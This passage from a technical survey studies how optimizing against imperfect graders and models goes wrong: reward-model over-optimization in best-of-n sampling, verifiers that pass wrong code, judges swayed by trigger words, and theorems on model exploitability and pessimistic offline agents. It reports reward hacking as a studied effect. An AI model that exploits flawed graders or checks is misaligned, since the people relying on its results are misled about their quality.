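On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. On the other two sets the penalty did better without the reward model, so the reward model made results worse there. Without the reward model, the program returns the most typical answer.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asks for the final number in a fixed format, and typical answers follow it. Of 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry, the reward model gave the highest score to a long, wrong one that ignored the format. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place. It also moved a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first among the answers to its question.

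Enlarging the small network made it predict the features more accurately but lowered final accuracy to between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller versions. Yu, Wu and Block explain that a network that also predicts the features of unusual answers accurately no longer detects those answers.

### Larger graders and more data

In the GSM8K test, accuracy also fell at large n with two newer graders, both small reward models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these do better on validation data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model trains against them.

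The most detailed recent measurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold grader had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached followed

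peak gain = a + b · √(log M)

with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. Using 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but a straight line in M fitted badly (0.571). The same slow growth appeared with the larger proxies, and also when a third of the labels were flipped at random, in a way that made close comparisons the noisiest.

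Their theory suggests letting the divergence grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Since the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the number of samples can grow in proportion to M. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can draw ten times as many samples, for a small gain. All these proxies are far smaller than the leading language models of 2026, so results from them are only weak evidence about the graders the largest developers use.

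### Answers that a program can check

A program can check formal proofs and the answers to math problems whose final answer is known, so these tasks need no learned grader. For most other tasks, the check is imperfect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies this for code, where a wrong program may still pass the unit tests.

Suppose a language model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. Sampling until a program passes then gives a correct one 10 / (10 + 4.5), or 69%, of the time, and drawing more samples cannot raise this. On a harder task, where only 1% of programs are correct, the figure is 17%. Accuracy levels off with more samples instead of falling, because every program that passes gets the same score, so further search doesn't favor stranger programs.

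A language model can still find wrong programs that pass the tests if it trains against them or becomes better at writing plausible code. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that stronger language models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check. It recommends remeasuring the check's error rate whenever the model changes.

Adding more judges does not always help either. Suppose all the judges share a weakness that makes each of them accept a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of three then accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports this effect for language models used as judges. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists further weaknesses, including judges that give credit for certain trigger words and rule-based checkers that reject correct answers.

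## What has been proved about wrong models and pessimism

The experiments so far don't settle how accurate a model has to be before an agent can safely plan with it. Theorists have proved limits on the harm a model error can do, and conditions under which a pessimistic agent does well on a fixed dataset. They have also proved that nearly every wrong model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. These theorems hold for idealized agents, and the systems in the earlier sections violate many of the theorems' assumptions.

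### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how closely a model must match an environment for its predicted returns to be reliable. Their simulation lemma applies to environments with a finite number of states, N. Suppose the agent plans T steps ahead and can earn at most G in that time. If every transition probability and average reward in the model is within about

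(ε / (N · T · G))²

of the true one, then the predicted return of every policy is within ε of its real return. The lemma leaves out a constant factor. Because G can grow in proportion to T, doubling the horizon can make the required accuracy 16 times stricter. The result covers all policies at once, including the one a planner picks because the model overrates it.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the modern form. Let δ be the largest share of the next-state probability that the model puts in the wrong place, over all states and actions. If a robot falls 3% of the time after some action and the model predicts 2%, the error for that action is 0.01. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly, the lemma becomes

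|real return − predicted return| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, or 100 at γ = 0.99. It appears squared because the model can mispredict a transition at each of about that many steps, and each early mistake can make the predicted rewards wrong at every later step. A mistake in a predicted reward affects only one step, so the total effect of reward errors grows linearly with the horizon.

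This bound becomes useless at long horizons, because its proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step. With δ = 0.01, it would count 200% of the probability as misplaced after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the share on which the model and the environment still agree, which keeps at least 1 − δ of its size at each step. At δ = 0.01, this share is at least 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The resulting bound is

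|real return − predicted return| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table gives both bounds for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Older bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound is the best possible in general, because some environments reach it exactly. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright and has a 1% chance at each step of falling for good, but the model never predicts a fall. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100, while the robot earns about 50 on average. Singh's rebuilt simulators, which almost never predicted a fall, had this kind of error.

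The loss from planning in the model is at most twice the error in the returns, because the model may overestimate the return of the policy that planning chooses by the full error and underestimate the return of the best policy by the same amount. With an effective horizon of 10 and δ = 0.01, the chosen policy's return can therefore be up to 1.65 lower than the best policy's.

A smaller upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a smaller loss. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, found that the checkpoint with the lowest one-step prediction error of the three it compared was the worst at planning towards distant goals. The checkpoints also differed in how much recent history they received, so accuracy may not be the cause. One-step tests also average the error over recorded situations, whereas the lemma depends on the largest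 error anywhere.

### Policies ranked in opposite orders

A model can get every return wrong and still be a good guide if it ranks the policies correctly. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), Bhamidipaty and co-authors therefore define exploitation by rank. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

real return of π > real return of π′, and predicted return of π′ > predicted return of π.

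Exploitability in this sense depends only on the model, the environment, the reward and the set of policies, so a model can be exploitable even if no planner searches it.

The theorem excludes two cases. In the first, the model or the environment is trivial, so all the policies earn the same return in it. In the second, the model and the environment are equivalent, so they rank all the policies in the same order. In every other case, an inverted pair exists as long as the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly.

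For a given policy, the proof compares the change in action probabilities that raises the real return fastest with the change that raises the predicted return fastest.

- **The directions differ.** Some change then raises the real return and lowers the predicted one. A small step that way and a small step back give the two policies of an inverted pair.
- **The directions are opposite.** Any step along them raises one return and lowers the other, which again gives an inverted pair.
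- **The directions agree throughout the open subset.** Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in this way on a small region without doing so everywhere. The model and the environment are then equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

Suppose a policy consists of two probabilities, p and q, of taking a certain action in each of two states. Near the current policy, raising p by 0.01 raises the real return by 0.01, and changing q has no effect. In the model, raising either one by 0.01 raises the return by 0.01. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.02 therefore raises the real return by 0.01 but lowers the predicted return by 0.01. If q has only a hundredth of p's effect in the model, the two returns can still move in opposite directions, but only slightly. Raising p by 0.001 and lowering q by 0.2 raises the real return by 0.001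 and lowers the predicted return by 0.001.

The theorem does not show that a planner will choose badly. If three policies have real returns of 10, 2 and 1 and the model predicts 10, 1 and 2, the model is exploitable, but a planner that maximizes predicted return still picks the best policy.

The theorem also does not show that the loss is large. It holds even for the set of all nearly optimal policies, so excluding bad policies does not remove every inversion. But if every policy in the set is within 0.1 of the best one, the loss from choosing the wrong member of an inverted pair is at most 0.1.

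A finite list of policies contains no open subset, so the theorem does not apply to a planner that compares 300 fixed candidates. A wrong model may rank such a list correctly, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which conditions make this possible.

### The safe horizon

To set aside negligible inversions, Bhamidipaty and co-authors introduce a tolerance ε. They count an inversion only if π beats π′ by more than ε in the environment and loses to it by more than ε in the model. For this to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's bound rules this out up to an effective horizon of

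H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so reducing the error a hundredfold lengthens the horizon only about ninefold.

The table gives the safe horizon for other tolerances. In the last column, the tolerance is always a tenth of the largest possible return, so it grows with the horizon.

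| Model error δ | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance of a tenth of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 1,112 |

A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is proportional to the largest return, the safe horizon grows almost as fast as the error shrinks.

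The formula gives the worst case. Bhamidipaty and co-authors searched at random for exploitable models of a three-state environment and measured the inversions at an effective horizon of 10. In one example, the model error was 0.81 and the largest inversion was 0.66, compared with a worst case of 8.79. In another, the error was 0.64 and the largest inversion was 4.35, compared with a worst case of 8.52.

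A single bad prediction is enough to make the guarantee nearly useless, because δ is the largest error over all states and actions. When LeWM predicted that the gripper held a cube it had missed, the error for that state and action was 1. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps at a tolerance of 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The error also does not depend on distance. If a model predicts a single next state and the true one is a millimetre away, δ is still 1. Latent models of this kind, such as LeWM, therefore get almost no guarantee from the formula, even when their mistakes are harmless.

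### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

One restriction that Arumugam and colleagues tested was planning with a smaller discount factor than the task's. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can help even when computing power is not a limit. The planner is less able to overfit because a shorter horizon reduces the number of policies it can choose from.

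For fixed rewards, the number of policies that are best under at least one possible set of dynamics depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, only one policy qualifies, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Raising γ can add policies but never removes one. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies qualify once γ is close enough to 1.

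Their bound on the planner's loss has two parts. For rewards of at most 1, it is

loss ≤ [ 1/(1 − γ_task) − 1/(1 − γ) ] + [ 2/(1 − γ)² ] · √( log(2·S·A·M/p) / (2n) )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of samples of each action in each state, M is the number of policies that qualify at γ, and p is the probability that the bound fails. The first part of the bound is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as γ approaches the task's own discount factor. The second part is the loss from errors in the estimated dynamics. It grows with γ and shrinks as n increases, so the best γ rises with more data.

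The bound is too loose for choosing γ in practice. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each action in each state, γ_task = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of more than 170 with 95% confidence, although no policy can lose more than 100. The experiments are better evidence for planning with a discount factor below the task's. Jiang and colleagues used small random environments of the kind Arumugam and colleagues used later, with a task discount factor of 0.99. The best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

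They also found a way to choose γ without trials in the real environment. They split the recordings into three parts, planned in a model learned from two of them, and evaluated the policy in a model learned from the third. They averaged the results over the three possible splits, and the discount factors chosen this way did almost as well as the best fixed one for each amount of data. However, random behaviour in ten states covers most actions. With a narrow dataset, the planning and testing models would lack data on the same actions. A mistake in the recordings, like the one Tian and colleagues found on Wall, would also affect both models.

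A similar effect occurs when the simulator is accurate but the search uses few simulated runs, because the search tree is then a poor model of the environment. Jiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with an accurate simulator of a rover that collects rocks. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

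*HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon of a CEM planner that used a learned world model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the planner earned 9% to 86% less on three of the tasks than at the standard horizon of 6. Compounding prediction errors would explain this, but the planner also had to search longer plans with the same number of samples, which weakens the search.

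A short horizon gives little weight to later rewards, and the safe-horizon formula does not account for this. At an effective horizon of 11, the formula guarantees only that policies are ranked correctly by their returns discounted at γ = 0.91. If the task rewards success a hundred steps later, that ranking may favour the wrong policy. The effective horizon also differs from rollout length. Shortening the rollouts of an agent such as MBPO leaves its discount factor near 0.99, so it does not bring the agent within the safe horizon.

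### A guarantee for pessimistic agents

A model learned from a fixed dataset is usually very wrong about some actions, so a guarantee based on its largest error is of little use. Kearns and Singh had already confined the analysis to "known" states, where the agent had tried every action often enough. In their model, any transition out of the known states leads to one extra state, which the agent never leaves and where it gets zero reward. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so apart from estimation error in the known states, this model never overstates a policy's return.

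MOReL's terminal state works in much the same way, but Kearns and Singh also used theirs for exploration. They computed a second policy that tries to reach the extra state, which sends the agent to collect data where it has little. Similarly, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that changing the sign of the bonus that encourages an online agent to explore turns it into an uncertainty penalty for offline learning.

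The argument is simplest for a single decision. Each action has an estimated value and an uncertainty Γ, which is valid if the true value is within Γ of the estimate. The agent chooses the action for which the estimate minus Γ is highest.

1. Suppose the best action is truly worth 1, its estimate is 0.9 and its Γ is 0.2. Its score is 0.7.
2. The chosen action has the highest score, so it scores at least 0.7.
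3. Because Γ is valid, the chosen action is worth at least its score. The loss is therefore at most 0.3.

In general, the loss is at most twice the uncertainty of the best action, no matter how many other actions there are or how uncertain they are. Without the penalty, one of those other actions could look best by chance. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation and show that a valid penalty removes it.

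For longer tasks, their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it estimates the value of every action in every state from the data and the values already computed for the next step, and then subtracts Γ. The loss of the resulting policy satisfies

loss ≤ 2 · sum over steps of the average Γ along the best policy's path

If an episode lasts ten steps and Γ averages 0.05 along that path, the loss is at most 1, even if the data are poor everywhere else. Earlier theorems usually required data on everything that any policy might do, which few real datasets contain.

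Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a related guarantee in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) for problems small enough to list every state and action in a table. Their agent also uses a cautious lower estimate. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021) describes the guarantee as needing only partial coverage, meaning that the data cover what the best policy does.

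Pessimism cannot make up for missing data on the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues proved this for environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these environments, no algorithm can do better than pessimism in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the episode length.

### Where the assumptions fail

**Valid uncertainty.** The guarantee holds only if Γ bounds the error for all states and actions at the same time, which is a stricter condition than being right on average. In the example with 100 plans, subtracting two standard deviations from every score worked well. But for a 95% chance that all 100 true values lie within Γ of their estimates, Γ has to be about 3.5 standard deviations, which is 0.35 for a familiar plan and 7 for an unfamiliar one. If the best plan is unfamiliar, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 14,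 which is too large to be useful.

Learned uncertainty estimates are much less reliable than the standard deviations in that example, as Singh's test of the released robot model showed. Jin and colleagues derive a valid Γ for the linear case, but nobody has a comparable method for deep networks.

The only assumption Jin and colleagues make about the dataset is that its rewards and next states come from the environment in which the agent will act, no matter how the recorded actions were chosen. The Wall recordings broke this assumption because they contained wrong positions. Li and colleagues broke it deliberately by training a robot's world model mostly on simulated transitions.

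Kearns and Singh's guarantee is practical mainly when there are few states, because the number of visits that make a state known grows with the fourth power of N · T · G / ε. Doubling the number of states, N, therefore requires 16 times as many visits to each one. A robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, so if each image counts as a state, it may never revisit one. The exploitability theorem also assumes finite sets of states and actions, and Bhamidipaty and co-authors leave continuous and partly hidden states to later work.

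The failures that Sims and colleagues found with the true dynamics and no penalty are consistent with the theorem, which limits the loss to zero if a Γ of zero is valid. Γ has to cover the error in the whole estimate, including error in the value of the next state. The algorithm in the theorem computes that value for every state, working back from the end of the episode. Truncated rollouts, however, end in states whose values no update ever trains, so a penalty that measures only errors in the dynamics is too small there. The much longer rollouts that Ni and colleagues used bring practice closer to the theorem, provided that the model stays accurate for hundreds of steps.
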